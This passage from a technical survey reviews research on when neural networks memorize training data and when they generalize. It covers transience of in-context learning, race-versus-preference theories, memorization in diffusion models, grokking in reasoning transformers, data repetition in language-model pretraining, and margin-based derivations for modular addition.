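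The starting bias depends on each predictor's complexity, which is in principle the length of the shortest program that carries it out. Nobody can calculate that length, so the researchers compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and used the size of the smallest file they could get. The memorizing predictor needs a table of all the training urns, which grows with diversity, while the generalizing predictor's code stays the same. They made each predictor's prior probability proportional to 2^(−size^β), where β adjusts how heavily the network penalizes complexity.

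Suppose the memorizing predictor compresses to 16,600 bits and the generalizing one to 10,000. If these lengths were used unchanged, the gap of 6,600 bits would rule out memorization for an extremely long time. Setting β to 0.5 replaces each length with its square root, which reduces the gap to 129 − 100 = 29 bits, or 20 in natural-log units.

Together, the two parts give

log odds of memorizing = γ × steps^(1 − α) × loss gap − complexity gap

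Early in training the complexity gap dominates, and the network generalizes. Evidence builds up with every step while the complexity gap stays the same, so the network eventually memorizes. The changeover comes when the log odds reach zero, at

steps = (complexity gap / (γ × loss gap))^(1/(1 − α))

If α is 0.5, γ is 1, the loss gap is 0.1 and the complexity gap is 20, the right side is 200², or 40,000 steps. Doubling the complexity gap quadruples the time to 160,000 steps. Higher diversity also shrinks the loss gap, and halving that gap quadruples the time again, to 640,000 steps.

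p also changes quickly on this scale. In the first example, it is below 0.01% at 10,000 steps, then rises from 27% at 36,100 to 73% at 44,100. So a network trained for any ordinary length of time would seem to have a sharp diversity threshold, even though the formula contains no special number of tasks.

### How far the formula predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 grids of training times and diversities, each based on 11 training runs. For each grid, they fitted only three numbers, α, β and γ, to 80% of the grid and kept the rest for testing. The predictions closely matched the networks' answers.

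| Task | Measure of agreement with the network's answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | R² | 0.97 |
| Labeling | Share of answers that agree | 0.92 |
| Urns | Rank correlation | 0.97 |

The value of p also correlated at 0.98 or higher with a direct measure of how close each network was to one predictor or the other. Removing any of the three constants made the fit worse.

These scores reach the third grade, but in an easy form, because the test points come from the same grids as the fitted points. The constants also don't carry over to other networks. For example, networks with wider MLP layers memorized at higher diversities, and the formula matched this because the fitted β fell as width increased. A researcher using a new width would have to fit β again.

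The formula also made three predictions about the changeover. Networks should move toward memorization more and more slowly, in an S-shaped curve when plotted against steps^(1 − α). The change should be fastest where the two predictors are equally probable. The time of transience should grow faster than linearly with diversity. The urn experiments agreed with all three predictions, which earns the second grade.

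The predicted times were less accurate at high diversity. To see transience with 256 and 512 urns, the researchers extended training to 2 million and 10 million steps and gradually lowered the learning rate. At the two highest diversities where they observed transience, it came later than predicted.

At a constant learning rate, networks stopped moving toward memorization before memorizing completely, although the formula predicts that they eventually would. Lowering the rate during training often fixed this, but not reliably. In one regression experiment, lowering the rate worked when it had taken 500 steps to reach its maximum but failed when it had taken 5,000, a difference the formula does not explain.

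The measure of complexity also has a problem. In three of the labeling grids, networks memorized at low diversity although the formula predicted that they would generalize. Memorizing a few labels is evidently easier for a transformer than learning to copy from the context, but the two programs compress to about the same size. The formula fitted well after the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five in those three cases, but this factor amounts to a fourth fitted constant, chosen after they had seen the mismatch.

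Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that networks above the diversity threshold only get closer to ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks generalized throughout 100,000 steps of training and kept approaching ridge regression. But they approached the memorizing predictor even faster, which the researchers interpret as the start of a slow shift from generalizing to memorizing. None of these runs lasted long enough to show that shift. Both task counts are also well below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues reported, although the networks were smaller too.

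The two groups' timing laws are compatible because they describe different events. The time at which a network is closest to ridge regression grows more slowly than diversity, with a power of 0.47. The formula gives the time at which the network is halfway to the memorizing predictor, which grows faster than diversity. A network can start moving away from ridge regression early and still take a very long time to reach the halfway point.

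### Complexity measured from the weights

Earlier in 2025, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues arrived at a similar trade-off using a different approach in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on the regression problem, with sets of 1 to 32,768 tasks and with an unlimited number. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, so every network trained on the same first task, and the researchers could compare them on it.

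They collected the outputs of all the networks at many points in training and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The analysis used no information about the two ideal predictors, yet its second direction corresponded to the difference between memorizing and ridge regression. At intermediate diversities, the networks' paths bent toward ridge regression before turning toward the memorizing predictor. The bend became more pronounced as diversity approached the threshold. The first two directions covered only 27.5% of the variation, so this picture leaves out much of the networks' behavior.

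The explanation draws on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. In the theory's standard approximation, a solution's score after n examples is

score = n × loss + complexity × log n

and the solution with the lowest score is the most probable. Complexity here means the local learning coefficient. It measures how quickly the set of nearby, almost equally good weight settings shrinks as one tolerates less extra loss. A solution that survives many small changes to the weights has a low coefficient. Since n grows much faster than log n, a simple solution can win early and a more accurate one later. Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficients of their transformers and report that the results support this account.

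In singular learning theory, the complexity penalty grows slowly during training, while for Wurgaft and colleagues it is constant but evidence accumulates at a decreasing rate. This affects how much a larger complexity gap delays the changeover. In singular learning theory, with a loss gap of 0.1, raising the difference in coefficients from 100 to 200 moves the changeover from about 9,100 examples to 19,800, slightly more than double. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, doubling the complexity gap quadruples the time at α = 0.5. The comparison is loose because n counts examples seen by an ideal Bayesian learner, not gradient descent steps.

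Each measure of complexity has a practical weakness. Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient only from the weights of a particular trained network, which is why Wurgaft and colleagues describe the earlier analysis as qualitative. Compressed code is available before training, but it does not reflect what is easy or hard for a transformer, as the labeling task showed.

### A race between two parts of a network

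In both accounts, a network changes its solution when the balance between loss and complexity changes. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) instead explains the diversity threshold by how fast a network learns each solution.

They used a simplified version of the character-labeling task. Each item is a list of 63 random numbers with one of two labels, assigned at random. The network sees 100 labeled items, then a query that repeats one of them, and has to give its label. Task diversity here is the number of items in the training set. Networks memorized the labels when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items and learned to copy them from the context when it had far more.

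A lack of room to store more labels can't explain why the network copies above a threshold of 10,000 items. Nguyen and Reddy trained the memorizing part of the network separately and found that it could learn sets of up to 50,000 items.

Their explanation uses a simplified model in which an MLP recalls memorized labels, a separate attention layer copies labels, and the model adds the logits from both. The copying part has two adjustable strengths: how sharply attention picks out the matching item, and how much the copied label counts. Each helps the other grow, so copying improves very slowly at first and then appears abruptly. Both strengths also grow at a rate proportional to the MLP's remaining error, so successful memorization slows copying down. Copying has almost no effect on memorization until it appears.

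As a result, the copying part can learn only a limited amount. Suppose the error of the memorizing part halves every 1,000 steps. Even with unlimited training, the copying part then gets the equivalent of only 1,443 steps at full speed. If it needs 1,000 full-speed steps, it appears after about 1,700 actual steps. If it needs 1,400, it appears after about 5,100, and if it needs 1,500, it never appears.

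In general, a network learns to copy if

time copying needs at full speed < total budget left by memorization

A larger set of items takes longer to memorize, which leaves more time for generalization. The comparison of memorization and generalization times in modular division is similar, but this theory derives one of the two times and explains how memorization can stop generalization altogether.

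### Testing the race

The derived time for copying is proportional to the number of items in the context. For the budget, Nguyen and Reddy had no theory, so they measured it in separate MLPs that only memorized. It grew as

(number of items)^0.7

At the threshold the two are equal, so the threshold should grow as the context length to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Doubling the context length should multiply the threshold by about 2.7. In full transformers trained with different context lengths, the measured exponent was 1.41. This is a clean example of the third grade because the predicted exponent came from networks that had no context to copy from.

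The race also explains why networks trained on the same data can end up with different solutions. The time needed to learn copying depends exponentially on one of the initial strengths, so small random differences in that strength become large differences in learning time. Near the threshold, some networks should learn to copy fairly soon and others should never learn. About 250 runs with close to 10,000 items split this way.

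Another prediction was that copying should fail more often if every context has exactly 50 items of each label. Because the query repeats one of the items, its label is otherwise slightly more likely to be the more common label in the context. This weak clue pushes the copying part in the right direction at the beginning of training, and balancing the labels removes it. Copying did fail more often with balanced labels, in runs with about 20 different starting points for each number of items. The researchers derived the effect before testing it, so the prediction gets the second grade.

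### Why copying fades

The same model gives a specific explanation of transience. Once copying works, the training loss is tiny and the memorizing part learns extremely slowly, but it doesn't stop. Without regularization, the copying strength also keeps growing, and the network never loses the ability to copy. If L2 regularization acts on the copying strength, the loss is approximately

loss = (loss left by memorization) × e^(−strength) + (λ/2) × strength²

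where λ is the strength of the penalty. As memorization improves, the first term shrinks, and maintaining a large copying strength is no longer worth the cost. With λ = 0.001, the best copying strength is about 5.2 when the loss left by memorization is 1. It falls to 1.7 when that loss is 0.01, and to 0.09 when it is 0.0001.

Copying also faded in the one-layer transformer when the researchers regularized the attention layer more heavily than the MLP. This conflicts with the earlier character-labeling runs, in which in-context learning faded without regularization and moderate regularization of the whole network appeared to prevent it from fading. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a penalty on a whole network affects its parts in ways that are hard to separate. That could explain why regularization sometimes preserves in-context learning, but not why in-context learning can fade without a penalty.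 In the character-labeling runs, stored labels probably also gave a lower training loss than copying, an advantage that the simplified model leaves out.

### Four circuits and two thresholds

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence that speed and long-run preference set different thresholds. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own probabilities for moving between them, and the training set contained a fixed number of chains.

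A network here can count how often each state occurs, or how often each state follows each other state. It can use either count to predict directly, which works on new chains, or to recognize one of the training chains and look up its table in memory. The networks used all four of these strategies. Which ones appeared, and in what order, depended on the number of training chains.

| Training chains | Order of strategies during training |
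|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Predict from single states, recognize the chain from single states, recognize it from pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Predict from single states, predict from pairs, recognize the chain from pairs |
| More than about 7,000 | Predict from single states, predict from pairs |

The researchers identified the circuits by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the answers changed. Prediction from pairs, like in-context labeling, relies on an induction circuit, which here looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. To recognize a chain, the network uses a different process, in which the first layer encodes each pair of neighboring states, the second attention layer averages these codes into a summary of the sequence, and the last MLP uses the summary to retrieve the probabilities. When the researchers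 inserted the summary of a sequence from one chain while the network was processing a sequence from another, the network predicted as if it were seeing the first chain.

#### The lower threshold

Near 94 chains, some networks formed the induction circuit and others went straight to memorization, with few in between, much as in the labeling task. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to how quickly each solution develops. The induction circuit takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorization slows as chains are added. Whichever circuit gets ahead then receives more of the training signal.

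They tested this by changing each speed separately. Slowing the growth of the induction circuit, without changing what the network computes from a given set of weights, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization by giving the last MLP the identity of the chain raised the threshold about tenfold. Both shifts were in the direction that the race predicts.

The doubling is the more informative result because the intervention changed neither the architecture nor the data, so each solution kept the same loss and program size. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues would predict no shift if its constants stayed fixed. Its supporters could reply that the starting bias belongs to the whole training procedure, so the constants should be refitted when the learning speed changes. But then the formula would be describing the effect of speed after the fact rather than predicting it.

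The researchers also derived how long the induction circuit takes to form. Like the copying circuit, it gets an initial push from weak statistical regularities, such as a slight tendency for a chain to return to the state it has just left. From the strength of these regularities they calculated that, when a network predicts only the last state of each sequence, the time should grow as

context length / log(context length)

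This held in a simplified network with only a few trained quantities and in a transformer without its first MLP, but it doesn't fully describe networks with more sophisticated optimizers or position encodings.

#### The upper threshold

Between the two thresholds, networks first generalize and later memorize. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the generalizing phase lasts, from the appearance of the induction circuit until the training loss falls below anything that prediction from pairs could achieve. Close to the upper threshold, the length grows as

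1 / (7,000 − number of chains)²

Increasing the number of chains from 5,000 to 6,000 halves the distance to the threshold, which makes the phase about four times as long. Increasing it to 6,500 quadruples the length again. At the threshold of 7,000, the formula gives an infinite time, so the network would never memorize.

No run can show directly that a network will never memorize. The figure of 7,000 comes from a curve whose exponent and endpoint the researchers fitted to the same runs, so it belongs to the first grade. They also estimated the share of chains each network would eventually memorize, which fell as the number of chains grew. A straight line through those results reaches zero near 5,000 chains. The two estimates agree only roughly, but both suggest that an upper limit exists.

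To find out what causes the limit, the researchers built a smaller model with only the circuit for recognizing chains. Adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs hardly changed the limit, while removing a layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities lowered it tenfold. Enlarging the summary raised the limit steeply. The limit therefore seems to come from the difficulty of retrieving the right probabilities from the summary. Given enough chains and a large enough summary, the small model learned to predict well on new chains, so the same circuit can carry out either a memorizing or a generalizing solution.

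This scheme makes the theories less contradictory than they first appear. Speed controls the lower threshold, which determines which solution the network learns first. Between the thresholds, the network later moves to the solution with the lower loss, as the loss-complexity formulas describe. Above the upper threshold, the network can't represent a memorizing solution that is better than the generalizing one. Gautam Reddy is an author of the race paper, the Markov chain paper and the paper by Wurgaft and colleagues, so the reconciliation comes partly from one research group.

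Researchers still disagree about what happens when task diversity is very high. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, a network eventually memorizes any finite set of tasks as long as memorizing lowers the loss, though this can take an enormous amount of time. Gibson and colleagues hold that a network never memorizes the tasks if their number exceeds a finite limit. Testing this with 7,000 chains would take too long, but a network with a narrower second MLP or a smaller summary should have a much lower limit, perhaps a few hundred chains. Researchers could train such a network on twice that many chains, continue far past the predicted changeover, and check whether it memorizes any of them.

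### Separating preference from speed

A direct test would slow the copying circuit at the start of training, as Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction circuit, and return it to normal speed once the network has memorized. If training has a long-run preference that it can act on, the network should eventually behave like one that was never slowed. If the solutions are in a race, memorization will already have removed the error that the copying circuit needed to learn from, so the difference between the two networks should remain.

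With a few hundred Markov chains, memorization has the lower loss, and both accounts predict that the network will end up memorizing. The labeling task with about 10,000 items is better for comparing the accounts, because either solution can bring the training loss close to zero and networks with different initial weights already end up with different solutions. That split is hard to explain by preference alone, because the loss-complexity formula assigns the same blend of solutions to every network with the same data and training time, whereas nearly all the observed networks ended up with one solution or the other.

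The same task allows a second test, similar to ungrokking. One network would first be trained on a constant supply of new items, so that it learns to copy, and the other on a fixed set of 10,000 items, so that it memorizes them. Both would then train on that fixed set. All the weights would need the same mild regularization, because without any penalty both networks would have almost no pressure to change, and a penalty on the attention layer alone would favor memorization from the start. If the two networks converged on the same solution, that solution would be the long-run preference. If they stayed apart, the researchers would still have to check whether the gap was slowly closing, since a weak preference can look like a race when the training run is short.

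## Image generators and language models

Researchers developed these theories mostly on synthetic tasks, where they know the rule and can list everything a memorizing network would have to store. Neither is true of photographs or ordinary text. A simple formula still describes when image generators begin to memorize. Language models are harder to analyze because no single circuit produces the correct outputs for all of their training data.

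### When an image generator starts to copy

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To train it, researchers add random noise to photographs, and the network learns to predict the added noise. If its predictions were perfect for the training set, every generated image would be a copy of a training photograph. Smoother predictions, close to the best ones for all photographs of that kind, produce new images. As in mixtures of tasks, the memorizing solution has the lower training loss, so a theory has to explain why image generators mostly do not learn it.

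Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, argue that training usually stops before memorization starts. They trained networks with about 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 celebrity portraits, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels in grayscale. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images, compared their overall statistics with those of unseen portraits, and counted copies. An image counted as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

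Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many portraits the network had trained on. Copies appeared later, at a time that grew with the training set:

time to good images ≈ 100,000 steps

time to first copies ≈ 300 steps × number of training images

A network trained on 1,000 portraits generates good new faces between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps, after which it starts copying the portraits. With 10,000 portraits, copying doesn't start until 3 million steps. With fewer than about 330, the network starts copying before it has learned to generate good faces. Doubling the network's width halved both the time it took to generate good faces and the time until it started copying, so the minimum number of portraits hardly changed between 1 million and 16 million parameters.

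Bonnaire and colleagues showed that copying can't be caused by a fixed number of viewings of each image. When they trained on up to 512 portraits per step, the network had seen each portrait about 150,000 times by the time copies appeared, in all but the smallest training sets. To test whether this number of viewings caused the copying, they used the whole training set at every step, so that the network saw each image once per step regardless of the size of the set. The time to first copies still grew in proportion to the number of images, which means that images in larger sets were viewed more times before copying began.

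### Why copying takes longer with more images

The researchers derived the same proportionality in a simpler network that they could solve exactly. Its first layer consists of p fixed random features, and training adjusts only the second layer. Each training example is a list of normally distributed numbers. Because the output is linear in the trained weights, learning splits into independent directions. The error in each direction shrinks as e^(−st), where t is training time and s is the learning speed in that direction, so each direction takes about 1/s to learn.

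The directions fall into two groups. The fast ones capture what all the data have in common, and their speeds don't depend on the number of training examples n. The slow ones capture the details of individual examples. When p exceeds n and the noise is weak, the time needed for the slowest of these is proportional to

p / (√(p/n) − 1)²

which is close to n if p is much larger. With a million features, for example, raising n from 100 to 400 raises this value from 102 to 416. If n exceeds p, the network has too few features to reproduce its examples and never memorizes them, however long it trains.

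The solvable model explains the proportionality, but the figure of 300 has to be measured. Bonnaire and colleagues found it by aligning the curves for all their training sets, so it is a fit and not a forecast of some curves from the others. But the formula makes third-grade forecasts possible from one measurement. Someone with 50,000 images could train on 1,000 of them until copies appear. If that took 300,000 steps, the full set should allow 15 million. Image quality levels off long before then, so stopping early does not reduce it. In grokking, the network memorizes first, so stopping early would prevent it from reaching the generalizing solution.

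The evidence is weakest for the largest training set, which has 32,768 portraits. The researchers counted copies for one to four million steps, but the formula predicts that copying from this set starts only after almost 10 million. In a longer run on the same set, the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps. Either overfitting starts later than the formula predicts, or a network of this size can barely memorize so many images.

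Developers also usually train diffusion models with Adam, whereas these experiments used gradient descent with momentum. With Adam, both times still appeared on synthetic data but were much shorter, so anyone using the formula would have to measure the constant again.

These results support the idea of a race between two training times, like the one in modular division, but they don't show competition between two circuits. The network seems to learn one function in increasingly fine detail. Circuit efficiency doesn't apply directly, because it compares solutions that fit the training data equally well.

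### Reasoning with stored facts

In 2024, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* applied efficiency theory to a task a little closer to language. An eight-layer transformer learned invented facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and some of the conclusions that follow from combining two facts. It fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on unseen conclusions was still below 10%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps.

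In the finished circuit, the lower layers find Michelle and the upper layers find her year of birth, so the upper layers need their own copies of the facts they use. Even with these copies, the circuit stores at most 80,000 items for 40,000 facts with about 7 conclusions per fact, while a memorizing network stores about 314,000.

However, the circuit failed a stricter test. The researchers had left 5% of the facts out of every conclusion in the training data, so the network saw these facts only on their own. Even after 2 million steps, it never learned to combine them, because training had never led it to store copies of them in its upper layers. On another task, comparing attributes such as two people's ages, the network did generalize to facts it had seen only on their own. It needed no second copy for this task because it looked up both facts in the same layers.

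He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, repeated the first task with a transformer that reuses the same layers, so one copy of a fact can serve both steps of the reasoning. This network eventually passed the stricter test. It fitted its training data after about 100,000 training steps. Over the next 200,000, it began to find the linking person, such as Michelle, for the facts it had seen only on their own. It gave the right final answers reliably only after a million steps.

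The researchers then added training conclusions that used each of these facts in both positions. Within 300,000 steps, every correct answer on the test went through the linking person, just as in the network that had grokked. They conclude that grokking gradually connects more facts to a circuit that already works for others, rather than discovering a new way of reasoning. The stricter test also fits poorly with a contest between stored and computed answers, because its conclusions were never in the training data, so the network had no stored answers to replace.

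When the added conclusions used these facts only in the second position, test accuracy again rose late, but the network no longer identified the linking person as an intermediate step. He and colleagues call this fake grokking.

The networks were then taught 2,000 new facts to test whether the circuits transfer. A network with the intended circuit could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a conclusion. It needed another long period of training or many more examples to use one as the second step, even though it had found the right linking person. Networks that had undergone fake grokking memorized the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

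Long training is therefore worthwhile mainly when examples of combined facts are scarce. With enough of these examples, a network learned the same circuit and transferred equally well without long training. These findings apply only to transformers that reuse their layers.

### A delay in language-model pretraining

Language models see most of their text only about once in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This makes memorization hard to define. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, defined it by the loss on each passage. They examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 training passages from each of four fields: mathematics, code, common sense and science. A passage counts as memorized from a given checkpoint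 if, from then on,

loss ≤ ε and |loss − final loss| ≤ δ

where ε and δ are small thresholds. To measure generalization, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmarks from the same fields.

Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized many passages, and this took more passages for mathematics and code than for the other two fields. Li and colleagues also matched groups of mathematics passages with groups of similar test questions. Accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the passages had leveled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorized later. The researchers call this local grokking because the timing differs from group to group.

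The delay is less striking than it sounds because the researchers had grouped the questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them consistently, so each group was bound to improve around a particular time. A passage can also meet the definition of memorization before the model has trained on it, because a model that predicts similar text well also has a low loss on new text. They acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalization.

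They looked for a cause in the model's routing. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends its input to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a group of passages leveled off, the model's routes for different passages became more alike, and its choices of experts became more consistent from one layer to the next. This consistency correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 to 0.99, far more reliably than training loss did. But these correlations were computed from at most ten checkpoints, and almost any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly.

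The study provides evidence of a delay, but not of competing circuits. Routes becoming more similar could mean that shared computation is replacing separate stored answers. To test this, researchers would have to disable the shared routes at successive checkpoints and see which answers the model loses, much as Nanda and colleagues did with frequencies in a model trained on modular addition.

### How often a model can reuse text

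High-quality text is scarce, so developers increasingly train on it more than once and need to know when repetition starts to do harm. Earlier formulas counted a second pass over n tokens as equivalent to δn new tokens, a third as δ²n, and so on. The total, including the first pass, can therefore never exceed n/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.75, the limit for a billion tokens is equivalent to 4 billion new ones, and the predicted loss levels off as the number of passes grows.

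*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss starts to rise after too many passes over the same data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore adds an overfitting penalty to the usual formula for loss. Each further pass adds more to the penalty than the one before, and the penalty also grows more than proportionally with model capacity per unique token.

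The cost of repetition, relative to fresh data at equal compute, follows a single quantity in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026):

z = (passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

A model with a billion parameters that makes 10 passes over 10 billion tokens has a z of 0.9. A model twice as large reaches the same value after 5.5 passes, and the smaller model reaches it after 19 passes if it has twice as much unique text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) also finds that larger datasets allow more useful passes, but in its analysis of linear regression, the number grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

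The spacing between repetitions of a text may also matter. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, measured how long a language model with 100 million parameters retains training text. They compared its loss on text from earlier in training with its loss on unseen text. The loss was lower on the earlier text, but this gap largely disappeared after another 1 to 5 billion tokens, and it faded at the same rate early and late in training. They suggest repeating text only once the model has begun to forget it.

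They then trained a model of the same size on repeated passes over 800 million tokens of mathematics problems, mixed with different amounts of web text. More web text means a longer gap before each problem is repeated.

| Tokens in one pass | Share of web text | Passes before accuracy peaked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | 6% | About 30 |
| 0.95 billion | 16% | About 125 |
| 1.6 billion | 50% | About 175 |

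These numbers are far above the four passes that developers often treat as a limit. Spacing probably explains only part of the delay, however. Between the first two rows, the gap grew by only 12%, yet the peak came four times later. A model trained on mathematics alone also did much worse than one trained with 6% web text, although the gaps were almost the same. Variety in the text seems to delay overfitting too, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Zuo and colleagues tested only one model size and one subject.

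In both the language-model studies and the image experiments, more unique data allows longer training before overfitting. But the language-model studies mostly measure loss or accuracy on new material. A developer can use these results to decide when to stop repeating text, but not to determine whether memorized examples have displaced a general rule.

### Does in-context learning fade in ordinary text?

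Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning faded on a synthetic task even though it still solved every training example. Most of the evidence from natural language does not show this fading. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured how much better models predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models ranging from two layers to 13 billion parameters, this difference changed abruptly early in training, then stayed about the same for the rest of training.

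Even a decline in this score wouldn't prove that in-context learning was fading. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that the score declined in all its models because predictions early in a text had improved more than later ones.

Tests on the open model OLMo-2 also show no general loss. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version could copy a repeated label from the first checkpoint tested. By 630 billion tokens it had also learned to find a label by the class of the example, and it could still do so at 3.9 trillion. On a different in-context task, in *From Copying to Composition* (2026), the model ranked the correct answer first on 53% of prompts at the end of the main training stage and on 69% at release. Between those two points, the developers changed the data mixture and averaged several models,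 so the gain may not come from longer training.

*Dual Process Learning* reports the closest thing to fading, in language models trained on books and Wikipedia. The researchers trained small classifiers to tell from a model's internal signals whether a word was a noun or an adjective. They then replaced the noun and adjective in sentences such as "The dog is happy" with random symbols, so that only position could reveal a word's class. Accuracy on these sentences rose early in the language model's training and then fell to chance. When the noun and adjective were swapped, as in "The happy is dog", the models increasingly relied on a word's usual class instead of its position. This is a shift from context to memory during natural-language training, but it concerns a narrow skill and is clearest for symbols the models had never seen.

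The lack of general fading is consistent with the theories, so it doesn't favor one over another. Texts constantly introduce new names and situations that memorized answers don't cover. Even where memorization would eventually dominate, the variety of tasks could delay that shift beyond the end of any actual training run.

The theories fit less well with the finding by Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, that models repeatedly lose and regain in-context abilities. In one test, a prompt contained simple arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by one whose answer was 8. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead. The model OLMo3-32B scored 81% on such problems after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. When the examples in a prompt labeled positive reviews as negative, models also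 switched between following the examples and following what they had memorized.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable over the same period, and a single training step barely changed the behavior. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues conjecture that generalizing and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which prevails. They also report that choosing the training text can steady the behavior, which supports the idea that recent data matters, but they didn't isolate the circuits. A race with one permanent winner can't explain these reversals. A long-run preference for one solution could explain them only if the two were so evenly matched that small differences in the data changed which one prevailed.

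### Measuring efficiency without a common task

Efficiency theory compares circuits that can each fit the whole training set, but any one circuit in a language model lowers the loss on only some tokens. One may copy names from earlier in a text, for example, while another recalls dates. To compare two circuits, researchers first have to choose tokens that both could predict, and the result may depend on that choice.

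A further problem is that circuits can share weights, so a circuit's efficiency depends on what else the network has learned. In an invented example, two circuits each need a squared norm of 5 on their own, but 3 of that belongs to parts they can share, so together they need 7. The second circuit then needs 5 if researchers measure it alone and 2 if they measure what it adds to the first.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* avoided both problems by counting stored facts instead of measuring norms, which was possible because the researchers had generated every fact themselves. The generalizing circuit it describes also consists largely of stored facts, so even there memorizing and generalizing aren't sharply distinct. A large body of text also has no single critical dataset size, because it contains thousands of examples of some rules and only a few of others, and adding more text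 brings new facts to store as well as new examples of old rules.

Researchers might still be able to make a narrower measurement by adding invented facts and conclusions to ordinary training text. One model would see conclusions that follow from the facts, and another of the same size would see random conclusions, which it would have to memorize, as with the random labels used by Varma and colleagues. If both models learned their conclusions equally well, the difference in their losses on the rest of the text would show how much capacity memorization takes from everything else. Repeating the comparison with more conclusions per fact would show whether memorization takes more capacity while the rule does not, as efficiency theory predicts.

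## Predicting the solution itself, not only the winner of two

The theories discussed so far compare solutions that researchers have already listed, such as a lookup table versus a rule, or storing labels versus copying them. A smaller body of work tries to derive the learned algorithm from the task, the architecture and the training objective. Most of it concerns modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had already shown that a transformer can add by rotating points on a circle, which left open why training arrives at that method.

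### Comparing all weight settings by their margin

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) start from the margin. This is how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's score on the hardest example, at a given parameter norm.

An earlier theorem by Colin Wei and colleagues covers networks in which scaling up all the weights only scales up the outputs. In these networks, the weights that minimize the penalized cross-entropy loss approach the largest possible margin as the penalty on the norm shrinks toward zero. This happens because the loss on an example falls roughly as e^(−lead), so almost all the remaining loss comes from the examples with the smallest lead. For instance, an example with a lead of 10 has about 22,000 times the loss of one with a lead of 20.

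Varma and colleagues compared the efficiency of two kinds of circuit. Morwani and colleagues used the margin, a closely related measure, to compare every possible setting of the weights.

Their network has one hidden layer, no bias terms, and neurons that square their input. Each neuron has three lists of p weights: u for the first number, v for the second and w for the answers. Given a and b, the neuron adds

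(u_a + v_b)² × w_c

to the logit of answer c.

The proof first looks for the best single neuron. Any list of p numbers is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Averaged over all sums and all wrong answers, and with the waves suitably aligned, a neuron's contribution to the lead is proportional to

sum over frequencies of (strength in u) × (strength in v) × (strength in w)

The norm limits the sum of the squared strengths. If a neuron splits that total evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product falls to 35% of its former value. The two products together give only 71% of what one frequency would. The best neuron therefore uses a single frequency.

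However, the best network uses all of them. There are two frequencies modulo 5. With the first alone, the right answer scores 0.69 higher than answers off by 1 and 1.81 higher than answers off by 2. With the second alone, these gaps are swapped. If a network divides its output equally between the two frequencies, the right answer scores 1.25 higher than every wrong answer, which is better because only the smallest gap counts toward the margin. Morwani and colleagues prove that every network with the largest possible margin has both properties. Other weight settings also give the right answer to every sum, but with a smaller margin.

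### What the proof assumes

The network needs at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, or 280 for addition modulo 71, and it must train on the complete table of sums. The proof also measures the weights with an unusual norm, called L₂,₃:

norm = (sum over neurons of (norm of the neuron's weights)³)^(1/3)

The cube in this norm matches the architecture, in which doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight. Dividing the output among several neurons therefore doesn't increase the norm. The ordinary norm adds up squares, so a network of this kind could lower it by concentrating its output in fewer neurons. The theorem thus doesn't explain why the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, trained with ordinary weight decay, used only five of 56 frequencies.

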